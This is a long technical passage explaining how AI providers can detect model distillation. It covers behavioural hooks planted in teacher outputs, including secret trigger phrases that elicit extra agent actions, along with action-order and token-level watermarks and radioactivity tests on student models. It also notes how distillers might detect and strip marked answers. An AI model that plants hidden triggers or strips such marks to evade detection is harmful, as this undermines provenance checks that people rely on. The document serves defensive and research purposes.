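The first test used two models from one family, with Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher and Qwen3.5-0.8B as the student. After training on the marked answers, the student ended 450 of 452 test answers (99.56%) with a question mark. A student trained on unmarked answers did so in 23 (5.09%).

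The main experiment used a larger teacher, Llama-3.3-70B, and small students from three other model families. The researchers trained 63 students on about 3,000 prompts each and collected 35,343 test answers. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether each answer contained the habit, and its judgments on questions agreed well with human annotators'.

In one version, the teacher had instructions to ask a question in every answer, and did so in 91% of them. In another, it had those instructions for about a fifth of the prompts, and asked questions in 18% of all answers. A third version replaced the question with advice tied to the user's goal, such as a sentence beginning "In practice, this works best when", again for about a fifth of the prompts. The table shows how often the students showed each habit.

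| Student | Questions, unmarked training | Questions, instructed every time | Questions, about a fifth of prompts | Advice, about a fifth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.0% | 80.9% | 15.5% | 11.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.7% | 73.6% | 32.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1.7% | 41.1% | 16.0% | 7.4% |

Students trained on unmarked answers gave this kind of advice in 1% to 2% of cases. The figures for advice are less reliable than those for questions, because the judge agreed less with people about advice once the researchers allowed for how rare it was. In the second version, OLMo asked questions almost twice as often as its teacher. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that its training may have concentrated too heavily on the tokens that carry the habit.

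The low rates in the unmarked column depend on the choice of students. All three began as base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Yang and colleagues chose them so that existing assistant habits would not confuse the results. A real suspect would probably be a finished assistant, and many assistants end answers with a question or an offer of help. If a suspect asks questions in 16% of its answers, the provider can't tell whether the habit came from the marked data or from the suspect's own developer.

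The provider could avoid this problem by making the habit depend on the subject. It might list forty subjects, toss a coin for each, and have its model ask questions only about those that came up heads. A student that had learned the pattern would ask questions more often about these subjects than about the others. A model that asks many questions for some other reason would not be expected to show this difference. Yang and colleagues did not test this. They selected the prompts for their partial versions arbitrarily, so the students had no visible rule to learn.

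To measure the effect on users, the researchers had 20 people hold five conversations each, one with an unmarked model and four with marked ones, and rate them on a five-point scale. The marked models used questions or advice in 20% or 50% of their answers. The unmarked model averaged 3.55, and the marked models' averages ranged from 0.10 below that to 0.20 above it. These differences are small, but the study was also small, and it left out the version with a question in nearly every answer, which student models learned best. It also covered only conversation, and an added question could break a customer's software that expects answers in a fixed format.

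### Extra steps in an agent's work

An agent's planted habit can also be a real, harmless action, which doesn't fail the way a call to a decoy tool does. Meng and colleagues call these hook actions and their method ActHook. A programming agent might print the name of the current folder, or list a folder's files after creating a file there. Programmers often do both, so neither looks suspicious in a record of the agent's work.

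ActHook ties each hook action to a secret phrase. It adds a hook action to some recorded agent runs and puts a phrase such as "It is an interesting question." in the user's prompt for those runs. A student trained on the data should take the hook action much more often when the prompt contains the phrase. The tester gives the suspect model the same tasks with the real phrase and with a meaningless substitute, "OK!", and compares the two rates. This solves the problem that *Asking Back* has with ordinary assistants, since a model that often lists files for unrelated reasons should do so equally often with either phrase.

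The training sets had 1,000 recorded runs for mathematics, 2,000 for web search and 2,000 for programming, and the researchers marked 5% of each set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced the programming runs, so this part of the experiment resembles the distillation of a commercial agent. The researchers measured detection by the AUC, the chance that a marked case scores higher than an unmarked one, so 50% is no better than a guess. The results below are for the student Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, with one task repeated eight times.

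| Task | AUC, independent hook | AUC, hook tied to context | Success, unmarked data | Success, independent hook | Success, hook tied to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99.5% | 96.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| Web search | 99.6% | 87.9% | 75.8% | 75.3% | 77.1% |
| Programming | 88.3% | 94.2% | 13.0% | 12.3% | 12.7% |

An independent hook, such as printing the folder's name, can go anywhere in a run, while one tied to context follows a particular event, such as the creation of a file. The share of test tasks the student completed, shown in the success columns, hardly changed. A larger student with 14 billion parameters learned the independent programming hook almost perfectly, but one with 3 billion barely learned either kind. Companies that distil commercial models usually train much larger students, so the method may work better on those students than on the ones in the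 table.

Meng and colleagues also give a formula for the number of test runs needed. Let *q*₀ be how often the suspect takes the action without the phrase and *q*₁ how often it does so with it. The values *z*₁₋α and *z*₁₋β are quantiles of the standard normal distribution, where α is the false-positive rate and β is the rate at which the test misses marked students.

$$n \ge \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}+z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)}\right)^2}{(q_1-q_0)^2}$$

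In the programming experiment, the phrase raised the rate of the independent hook by 41 percentage points. If the rate rose from 10% to 51%, a tester would need about 14 runs for a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 95%, and about 31 runs for a false-positive rate of one in a million. If the phrase raised the rate only from 10% to 15%, the tester would need about 660 runs for a false-positive rate of 1%.

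ActHook was designed for dataset publishers, who can write the secret phrase into the prompts. An API provider can't, because its customers write the prompts and the distiller keeps its own copy of them. The provider would have to choose something customers already write, such as the name of a particular programming library, and have its model take the extra action whenever it appears. Every customer who used that library would then pay for an unnecessary step, although a step such as listing the files in a folder would work and take almost no time.

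### Marks in the choice of action

Another approach influences which action an agent chooses when several would do, without adding steps. Researchers developed it because the usual watermark, which changes the choice of words or tokens, suits agents badly. One reason is that outsiders often can't see the tokens. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms in which 82.8% showed only the agent's actions. A distiller who uses a model's API directly does receive the text of each tool call, but that text leaves little room for a token watermark. Once an agent has decided to open a certain file, that decision determines almost every token of the command.

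Meng and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty is highest at the start of an action and then declines. When they marked commands by adding a small, harmless piece of code to each, the student models hardly learned the mark, and the average AUC was 55.5%.

An and colleagues put the watermark in the order of the agent's actions. At each step, a secret key and the last three actions together determine which of the available actions to favour. The system makes eight such selections, each usually containing three actions, and counts how many of them include action *b*. If the count is *s*(*b*) and the agent would normally choose *b* with probability *P*(*b*), the new probability is proportional to

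$$P(b)\,e^{2s(b)/8}$$

Being in all eight selections rather than none multiplies an action's relative likelihood by about 7.4. The detector counts the favoured actions in a record of what the agent did, then repeats the count with 1,000 random keys. If the real key gives a higher count than all of them, the p-value is 1 in 1,001. The method doesn't depend on the position of each action in the record, so a missing entry affects only the few steps around it.

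The researchers tested three small models on tool use, household tasks in a text-based simulation, and posting on a simulated social network. They obtained a p-value of 0.001 in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and 0.010 in the ninth. Unmarked agents had p-values between 0.41 and 0.83. They report that the marked agents remained as useful as before. However, their settings treat any action probability below 0.2 as 0.2, which could lead an agent to take actions it should avoid in more demanding work.

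Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, avoid changing the agent's probabilities. Their system, which has nothing to do with *Trace Rewriting*, is aimed at resellers that pass off a developer's agent as their own and can edit its records. It gives each available action *b* a number *r*(*b*) between 0 and 1, calculated from a secret key and the preceding action, and chooses the action with the largest value of

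$$r(b)^{1/P(b)}$$

The numbers look random to anyone without the key, and the agent chooses each action exactly as often as an unmarked agent would. The developer, who has the key, can see that the chosen actions tend to have high numbers. The developer scores each choice as −ln(1 − *r*), where *r* is the chosen action's number. The score averages 1 for an unmarked agent and 1.5 for a marked agent choosing between two equally likely actions. Over 25 such choices, the marked agent's expected total is 37.5 instead of 25, which is 2.5 standard deviations higher. If the agent has only one sensible action, the score averages 1 either way and the choice provides no evidence.

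TRACE adds a second mark by inserting redundant entries into the record at places set by another key. These entries call no tools, but they added 11 or 12 lines to the record of each household task.

With GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, the average success rate went from 77.2% to 76.6% on tool use, and from 82.4% to 83.6% on household tasks in familiar settings. A simpler watermark that openly favoured some actions cut success on those household tasks to 74.3%. Household tasks took more than twenty decisions each, and a single record identified the agent about 85% to 94% of the time at a 1% false-positive rate. The tool-use tasks offered only about 1.4 real choices each, so the developer needed ten records, including the redundant entries, to identify the agent reliably.

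Neither team trained a student, which is the main limitation for a provider worried about distillation. Both showed that a developer can recognise records of its own agent's work, which could help trace a stolen dataset. A student would be unlikely to inherit TRACE's redundant entries, because they are recorded as observations and, as Meng and colleagues explain, agents normally learn only from the actions in a record. A student might inherit a preference for certain actions, but only in situations that recur often enough in the data for it to learn what usually comes next.

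AgentWM, a related method, is designed to leave a signal that survives in models trained to imitate an agent. Gao and colleagues describe it as favouring some of several equivalent ways to use tools. *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (2026) applies a similar idea to systems in which one model assigns tasks to several others. It places the watermark in the choice between models that would do a task about equally well.

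*Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that if an agent favours the same actions in the same situations in every session, someone who reads enough records can work out these preferences and fake the watermark. As its title indicates, it proposes tying the watermark to a single session. But a student trained on many sessions would then find no consistent preference to learn, so a provider that wants to recognise students has to accept some risk of forgery.

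## Statistical watermarks in the wording of answers

The watermarks on agents' actions adapt a method that researchers first developed for ordinary text. That method spreads the watermark across many small word choices in every answer, so readers see nothing unusual.

### How a model picks its next token

A language model writes one token at a time. It takes the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 50,000 tokens or more, a score called a logit. The software then converts the logits *l* into probabilities:

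$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_i e^{l_i}}$$

It draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka compares two prompts in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*. After "The capital of Germany is", a good model gives nearly all the probability to "Berlin". After "The weather today is cold and", both "gray" and "overcast" fit, so the model may write either, and readers rarely care which. A watermark uses choices of this second kind. A provider can add a watermark without retraining the model, because each word is drawn after the model has calculated the probabilities.

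### Favouring a secret green list

One way to mark the draw is to change the probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method in which a function first turns the previous token into a number, always the same number for the same token. The software uses this number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, with a fraction γ of the tokens on the green list. If the function also depends on a secret key, outsiders can't reproduce the split.

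In the simplest version, the model can write only green tokens. This damages the text whenever the right word is red. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but if "Obama" is red, the model has to write something else. The main version therefore allows red tokens but favours green ones, by adding a fixed amount δ to the green tokens' logits. Setting δ = 2 multiplies a green token's probability relative to a red one by about 7.4. If a green word and a red word each have a 50% chance, the green word's chance rises to 88%. A red word that starts at 99.9% stays above 99%.

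The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It works out the green list for each position and counts the green tokens, *G*, among the *T* tokens of the text. A writer who knows nothing about the lists should hit green with a fraction γ of the tokens. The test measures how far the count exceeds that, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. So *z* is 30 / 7.07, about 4.2, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.00001. The lists are random, like the coin tosses earlier, so someone who happens to write just like the model gets no more green tokens than anyone else.

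Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at *z* = 4, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. They gave a small model, OPT-1.3B, the openings of news articles and had it write about 500 passages of 200 tokens each, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the test caught 98.4% of them. In the typical failure, the model had reproduced memorized human-written text, which left few word choices for the watermark to influence.

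At that rate, a provider that scanned a million human-written pages would expect about 30 false matches. Repetition can also cause false matches. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a biography that repeats the name fifty times gains fifty green tokens from one random event. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence once. A provider checking a distiller's dataset would need this correction, because answers to thousands of variants of one prompt are likely to share many phrases.

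### Changing only the source of randomness

The green list slightly changes which words the model prefers. In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, proposed a watermark that leaves the word probabilities unchanged, which he described that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. Aaronson explains in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the software replaces part of the randomness in the draw with the output of a pseudorandom function. TRACE uses the same rule, with its keyed pseudorandom numbers, to choose an agent's actions.

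Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares statistical watermarking to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their rolls from the digits of pi instead of a die. The game is as unpredictable as it would be with a die, but someone who knows about pi could recognise its digits in the list of moves afterwards.

SynthID-Text, developed at Google DeepMind, belongs to the same family. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it chooses each new token through a knockout tournament. The software combines the secret key with the last four tokens to produce a random seed, then uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary one random bit per round. It draws the contestants from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times. In each match, the token with the higher bit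 for that round wins, and a random choice breaks ties.

Raschka works through a tournament with three rounds and eight contestants. The table below adds a last column showing each word's overall chance of winning with these bits.

| Word | Model's probability | Bits for rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| gray | 50% | 1, 0, 1 | 82% |
| overcast | 30% | 0, 1, 0 | 8% |
| gloomy | 15% | 0, 0, 1 | 8% |
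| cloudy | 5% | 1, 0, 0 | 2% |

In Raschka's example, the draw produces "gray" four times, "overcast" twice, and "gloomy" and "cloudy" once each. The first round has four matches:

- "cloudy" meets "gray", both with a 1, and "cloudy" wins the tie;
- "gray" beats "overcast" by 1 to 0;
- "overcast" meets "gloomy", both with a 0, and "overcast" wins the tie;
- "gray" meets "gray".

In the second round, "gray" wins a tie with "cloudy", and "overcast" beats the other "gray" by 1 to 0. In the final, "gray" beats "overcast" by 1 to 0, so the model writes "gray".

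A short formula gives the effect of one round. Let *p* be a word's probability before the round, *g* its bit, and *q* the combined probability of all words whose bit is 1. After a match between two random contestants, the word's probability is

$$p' = p\,(1 + g - q)$$

In the first round of the example, *q* is 0.55, so "gray" rises from 50% to 72.5% and "overcast" falls from 30% to 13.5%. Applying the formula twice more gives the last column of the table. A real system can use the formula to calculate the winner's probabilities without running the tournament. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would otherwise require over a billion contestants for each token.

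Under this formula, the watermark doesn't favour any word in the long run. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so over many seeds *g* and *q* both average one half, and *p*′ averages *p*. "Gray" has an 82% chance after these four tokens, but "overcast" will be more likely after others, and across all contexts "gray" still comes up half the time.

To check a text, the detector recalculates the bits and averages them over all *T* tokens and *m* rounds:

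$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$$

Here *x*ₜ and *r*ₜ are the token and the seed at position *t*. Text written without the key should score about 0.5. The expected score for the word in the example is 0.61, and an excess this small becomes clear when it is repeated over many words.

Instead of watermarking its answers, a provider could in principle run its model on a suspicious text and check whether it would have chosen the same words. The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that this would flag people who merely write like an AI, and that running every model on every text would cost too much. The detector for SynthID-Text only has to calculate the watermark's bits, without running the model.

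Google tested the watermark on live traffic by comparing about 20 million marked and unmarked answers from its Gemini chatbot. Thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and Dathathri and colleagues found neither difference statistically significant. In a separate study with 3,000 questions, human raters showed no significant preference either. On a small model, the watermark slowed text generation by 0.57%.

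As a side effect, the watermark makes several answers to one prompt less varied, although each looks normal by itself. The same key and the same four tokens always produce the same bits, so the watermark favours the same next words each time that context comes up in a new answer. Dathathri and colleagues found that this loss of variety was smaller than with Aaronson's method at a given level of detection. The loss could affect a distiller who collects many answers to each prompt to get a range of solutions.

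### Why code carries little signal

All these methods require the model to have several plausible next tokens to choose from, and code, like an agent's commands, often leaves few. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of the line `for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]`, whose first few tokens almost determine the rest. A person and a model would probably write it the same way, and forcing a different token would break the code. Researchers call such text low-entropy because each token is easy to predict.

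Kirchenbauer and colleagues also prove how the number of green tokens depends on the model's freedom of choice. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the expected number of green tokens is at least

$$0.88\,T S, \qquad S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_k \frac{p_{t,k}}{1 + 0.76\,p_{t,k}}$$

where *p*ₜ,ₖ is the probability of token *k* at position *t*. If the model is certain of every token, *S* is about 0.57 and the bound comes to half the tokens, exactly what chance would give. If it spreads its probability thinly over many tokens, *S* approaches 1 and the bound approaches 88%. The news passages averaged 0.807, for a bound of 142 green tokens out of 200, and they did better than that.

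Short answers contain too few word choices to give a clear result, and factual answers offer fewer choices per sentence. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the only correct next word is "Mathematica". If Claude corrects the grammar of someone else's essay, only the corrections can carry the watermark. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, but that arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments, can carry it.

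In the news passages about 80% of tokens were green, so the expected *z* reaches 4 after about 44 tokens. Suppose that in a piece of code only one token in ten can be chosen as freely, and that the others are green half the time by chance. The green share then falls to 53%. Its excess over 50% is a tenth of what it was in the news passages, so the detector needs a hundred times as much text, about 4,400 tokens or several hundred lines, to reach the same expected *z*.

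Distillers collect a lot of this material, including code, tool calls and worked solutions to problems with one right answer. The models they most want to copy may also carry weaker marks, since Dathathri and colleagues note that the next token tends to be more predictable in larger and more advanced models. It also tends to be more predictable in models trained on human feedback.

A provider that obtains a distiller's dataset can make up for this weak signal by testing many files together. A hundred code files of 500 tokens each would give an expected *z* of about 13 at the same 53% green share, as long as the detector ignored repeated boilerplate. That would be strong evidence that the provider's model wrote much of the code, even if no single file gave a clear result. Detection is harder if the provider has only the student model, because the student must first have learned the weak pattern.

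### What providers have deployed

Google was using SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbots by October 2024. European law prompted the wider move to watermark text. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a form that software can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to *AI Transparency*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

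A code of practice sets out one way to comply. According to the European Commission, signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show regulators that their own methods are adequate. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers. The Commission's list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but none of the six companies that the US agencies accuse of distillation.

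Anthropic has gone furthest in watermarking text among the three large US providers whose plans for text are public. It announced on 14 August 2026 that new Claude models would mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now also lists older models, going back to Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. The watermark covers text from the API, Claude Code and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, in every country where Anthropic offers Claude. Anthropic says it does not yet have a durable way to limit the marking by region.

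Raschka questions whether EU law should reach so far. One reply Raschka quotes is that Anthropic can't know, when Claude writes a text, whether someone will later use it in Europe. The worldwide coverage is useful to a provider worried about distillation, since a reseller's network of accounts could be anywhere.

API customers can change the settings for the random draw, which may make the watermark unreliable with Sonnet 4.6. These settings are the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, and two related ones that limit the choice to the most likely tokens. Anthropic lists no such problem for its newer models.

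Anthropic says the watermark contains nothing that could identify a user, an organisation or a conversation. A provider could give each account its own key, but this would produce chance matches, as separate canaries do. With 24,000 keys and a threshold of *z* = 4, a text without a watermark would match 0.7 keys on average, so the provider would need a much higher threshold and longer texts.

OpenAI announced a text watermark later, on 5 October. In July it was still working to extend its marks to text, according to its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), and in August Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* described its efforts as focused on images and audio. The text watermark, called textGrain (Abu-Fadel, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, 2026), also covers code (Bonk, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to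 text and code*, 2026).

OpenAI applies textGrain to ChatGPT and its programming assistant Codex only in the EU. API customers anywhere can opt in (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). An opt-in watermark suits businesses that have to label their own products, but it offers almost no protection against distillation, because a distiller using the API can leave it off. OpenAI could in principle switch it on for accounts it suspects.

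Google signed the EU's transparency code in July. It pointed to SynthID as part of its approach and warned that overlapping labels could confuse people (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). Dathathri and colleagues describe the text watermark in the Gemini chatbots but don't mention the API. Google released the software for SynthID-Text in 2024, and Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* explains how other developers can use it to mark their own models' text. Those developers choose their own keys, so publishing the method didn't reveal Google's keys.

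Meta's announcement, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), discusses the company's work on labelling images and a tool for detecting them. Microsoft and Mistral have also signed the code, but a signature doesn't show which method a company uses for text.

The public can't yet check text for most of these marks. Google opened a detector to everyone on 7 October (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*), but *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) lists only images, videos and audio as accepted files. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, and those who can apply to use it include regulators, journalists, researchers and companies that need to check their own Claude output, along with some other groups. OpenAI offers access to researchers first,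 according to *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

### From labelling text to detecting students

Providers introduced these watermarks to label AI-generated text, and neither of Anthropic's two explanations of its watermark mentions distillation. Claude's watermark came too late for the campaigns that Anthropic described in February and June, so testing the accused companies' models for it could give a negative result even if every accusation were true.

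The test on text still can't show that anyone trained a model on the answers that distillers collect now. A student model doesn't run the teacher's tournament, so its text will carry the pattern only if it has learned to prefer the words that the key favoured. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that this can happen, but a provider would need evidence that it happens with its own watermark at the strength it uses.

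Labelling text and catching distillers also require different properties in a watermark. A study for the European Commission (2026) judges watermarks partly by how hard they are to learn and forge, but a watermark can reveal a student model only if the student can learn it. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting, with more than two contestants in each match, which is easier to detect but lowers the quality of the text. A company that marks every customer's answers to meet a legal duty has good reason to choose the weaker setting.

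Access to the detector creates a similar conflict. Goedecke expects EU rules to eventually require free detection for everyone in the EU. This would help readers and teachers, but distillers could also use it to find which of their collected answers are watermarked, then rewrite or discard those answers before training.

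## Testing a suspected model for a watermark

Radioactivity is the trace that a watermark leaves in a student. Suppose "gray" is on the green list after "cold and". A watermarked teacher writes "gray" there more often than it otherwise would, and a student trained on many of its answers learns to do the same. Over thousands of such contexts, the student develops a slight preference for the tokens that the key assigns to the green list. It can learn this without the key, and its maker may not know that there is a watermark.

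The idea comes from image recognition. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* recounts that in 2020 Sablayrolles and colleagues altered pictures so that any image classifier trained on them would carry a detectable trace. The paper found the same effect, called radioactivity, in language models trained on watermarked text. Gu and colleagues had already deliberately trained models to write watermarked text without special software, which matters to developers who release a model's weights and can't control how others run it. In 2025 researchers used radioactivity to test whether models had trained on copyrighted datasets or on benchmark questions (benchmarks are standard tests for models). *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes these uses and applies the method to the distillation of reasoning traces.

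### Recreating the right contexts

The green list after "cold and" is unrelated to the green list after "wet and". Learning to write "gray" after "cold and" therefore doesn't teach a student which words are green after "wet and". The student favors green tokens only in contexts that preceded a watermarked choice in its training data, so the tester has to recreate those contexts.

This is easier if the watermark has a short window, which is the run of preceding tokens that determines the green list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible windows of one token and 2.5 billion of two. A longer window recurs less often in the training data, so the student learns less about it.

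*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* measured the effect on student models trained only on watermarked text. The table gives typical p-values from scoring 30,000 tokens of the students' output.

| Window | Green list | Aaronson's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| 2 tokens | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 4 tokens | 0.04 | 0.002 |

SynthID-Text's four-token window doesn't cause problems for labelling text, but it puts the watermark in the bottom row of this table when a provider tests a student model.

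### The open-weight test

With the student's weights, the provider can put the suspect in exactly the right contexts. The procedure has five steps.

1. The provider gathers text that its own model wrote with the watermark. The best choice is the answers it sent to the accounts it suspects. Otherwise it generates new answers on the same subjects.
2. It feeds this text to the suspect and records, at each position, the token that the suspect considers most likely to come next. The suspect always sees the teacher's real text up to that point, whatever it predicted before.
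3. It discards repeats and any prediction that the suspect could have copied from earlier in the same text.
4. It scores the remaining predictions with the secret key, just as it would score the tokens of a suspicious document.
5. It runs the same test on controls, such as models that did not train on its answers, and with keys that it never used.

The third step prevents false alarms. If a text reads "The weather is nice. The weather is nice.", almost any model will predict the second "nice" by copying the first. If "nice" is green, an innocent model will appear to have been trained on watermarked text. The tester therefore scores each window only the first time it occurs in a text, and counts each combination of window and predicted token once across all texts. A valid test should give innocent models an average p-value of 0.5. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, the average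 was 0.46 with both precautions and 0.05 without the first.

Sander and colleagues used this procedure to compare three watermarks: SynthID-Text, Aaronson's method, and their own TextSeal. TextSeal is a variant of Aaronson's method that switches randomly between two keys, so the same prompt can produce different answers. All three used a window of three tokens. They had the teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, work through 5,000 mathematics problems. They discarded traces that were unfinished, repetitive or wrong, much as a distiller would, and fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-3B on the rest.

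| Watermark | Traces kept | Student's accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 75.5% | – |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 75.2% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Aaronson's method | 1,991 | 78.8% | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 79.9% | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |

Accuracy here is on GSM8K, where the student scored 64.5% before the training. The watermarks did not make the answers less useful for training the student, so the distiller would not have noticed them from a drop in quality. They also had little effect on the quality of the provider's answers. In a separate test, a larger model, Qwen 3.5-27B, averaged 70.6% accuracy on twelve benchmarks with or without TextSeal. In 6,000 pairs of answers from another model, human judges preferred the marked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times, and had no clear preference in the rest.

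The p-values are tiny, but they come from favourable conditions. Every training trace carried the watermark, and the researchers tested the student on those same traces. The table also has only one student per watermark, so it can't show what share of students the test would catch at a given false-positive rate. The exact exponents deserve little weight either. The paper's comparison of ways to weight the tokens gives a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ for TextSeal.

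### The black-box test

A provider without access to the suspect model's weights can send it prompts like those the distiller probably used and collect the answers. The provider then scores only the tokens whose preceding window also occurs in watermarked text from the teacher, because elsewhere the student had no chance to learn the pattern. This filter removes noise and, in one comparison, lowered the p-value from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² after 75,000 scored tokens.

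Copying is a greater danger here than in the open-weight test. If the provider's own model wrote the prompts, they carry the watermark too, and a suspect that repeats part of a question in its answer repeats the watermark with it. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* tested a model that had never trained on marked text and got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. The average rose to 0.42 when the test left out every window that appeared in the prompt. A provider that failed to leave these windows out would be nearly certain to accuse an innocent company, with evidence that looked overwhelming.

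The main experiment in that paper used Llama-2-chat-7B as the teacher and Llama-1-7B as the student. The training set had 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, about 14 million tokens, and the researchers varied how much of it carried a green-list watermark with a window of two. The table shows the smallest watermarked share they tested that still gave strong evidence.

| Text the provider holds | Open-weight test | Black-box test |
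|---|---|---|
| The answers the student trained on | 1% marked (p < 10⁻³⁰) | 1% marked (p < 10⁻¹⁰) |
| Only new answers from the same teacher | 5% marked (p < 10⁻⁵) | 10% marked (p < 10⁻⁵) |

The first row shows how much a provider gains by keeping the answers it sends to suspicious accounts, even if it doesn't know which of them the distiller used. With 5% of the training data marked, the open-weight test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶ when the student had trained on one in a thousand of the provider's stored answers, 10⁻¹⁶ for one in twenty, and less than 10⁻³⁰ for one in ten. Stored traffic from a reseller could therefore be useful even if most of it came from unrelated customers.

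The black-box test also needs more text. With a tenth of the training data marked, new answers from the teacher and 250,000 tokens, the open-weight test reached a p-value of about 10⁻¹², while the black-box test reached only 10⁻³. If evidence grows with the square root of the number of tokens, as is usually assumed, the black-box test would need about five times as many tokens to match the open-weight result. The main black-box runs scored 600,000 of the 1.5 million tokens that the student wrote in response to around 10,000 queries. A company that monitors its own traffic might notice that many queries.

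The prompts should match what the distiller collected. In one experiment, a student trained on marked English text gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ when prompted in English, but p-values from about 10⁻⁸ to 0.008 when prompted in four other languages. A provider that doesn't know what the distiller collected can test several subjects and combine the p-values, as long as it includes every test, not just the successful ones.

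The paper also tested a watermark that carries a short message of 8 to 32 bits, and recovered part of the message from the student's text. Recovery was easier with more marked data and harder with longer messages. In principle, the message could be a customer number, which would link a student to the account that supplied its data.

### How many tokens a test needs

Let γ be the share of green tokens expected by chance and ε the student's excess over it. If the tester scores *N* independent tokens, the expected result is

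$$z = \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{z^2\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the student picks green tokens 51% of the time. The excess ε is then 0.01, and reaching *z* = 4 takes 16 × 0.25 / 0.0001 = 40,000 tokens. A watermarked document reaches the same *z* in a few dozen tokens because its excess is about thirty times as large.

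With 40,000 tokens, however, the student's score is as likely to fall below 4 as above it, so the test would catch only half of these students. Catching 95% of them at the same threshold takes about 80,000 tokens.

Distillers usually mix the teacher's answers with other data. If marked text makes up a tenth of the training set and the student's excess, ε, shrinks in proportion, the student picks green tokens 50.1% of the time. The number of tokens the tester needs is proportional to 1/ε², so it rises by a factor of 100, to about 4 million for an expected *z* of 4.

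This calculation assumes that the scored tokens are independent, so the tester has to remove repeats. It also assumes that an innocent model would pick green tokens exactly half the time, and that marking a tenth of the data produces a tenth of the excess. The last assumption can be checked by working backwards from the p-values in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. Students trained only on marked text picked green tokens about 5.2 percentage points more often than chance by this calculation, and the excess was between 0.6 and 1.1 points when a tenth of the data was marked.

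Tenfold dilution therefore cut the excess by a factor of roughly five to nine, which would raise the number of tokens needed by a factor of about 25 to 70. The excess fell least when people had written the other 90% of the data. It fell further when the rest was unmarked text from the same teacher, perhaps because that text contained many of the same windows without the preference for green tokens.

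The assumed 51% may be too high. The same kind of calculation for the SynthID-Text student in *TextSeal* gives a *z* of about 7.5 using 1.4 to 2.2 million tokens. An expected *z* of 4 would therefore take roughly 400,000 to 600,000 tokens, at least ten times as many as in the 51% example, even though all of that student's training data was marked and the researchers had the exact traces.

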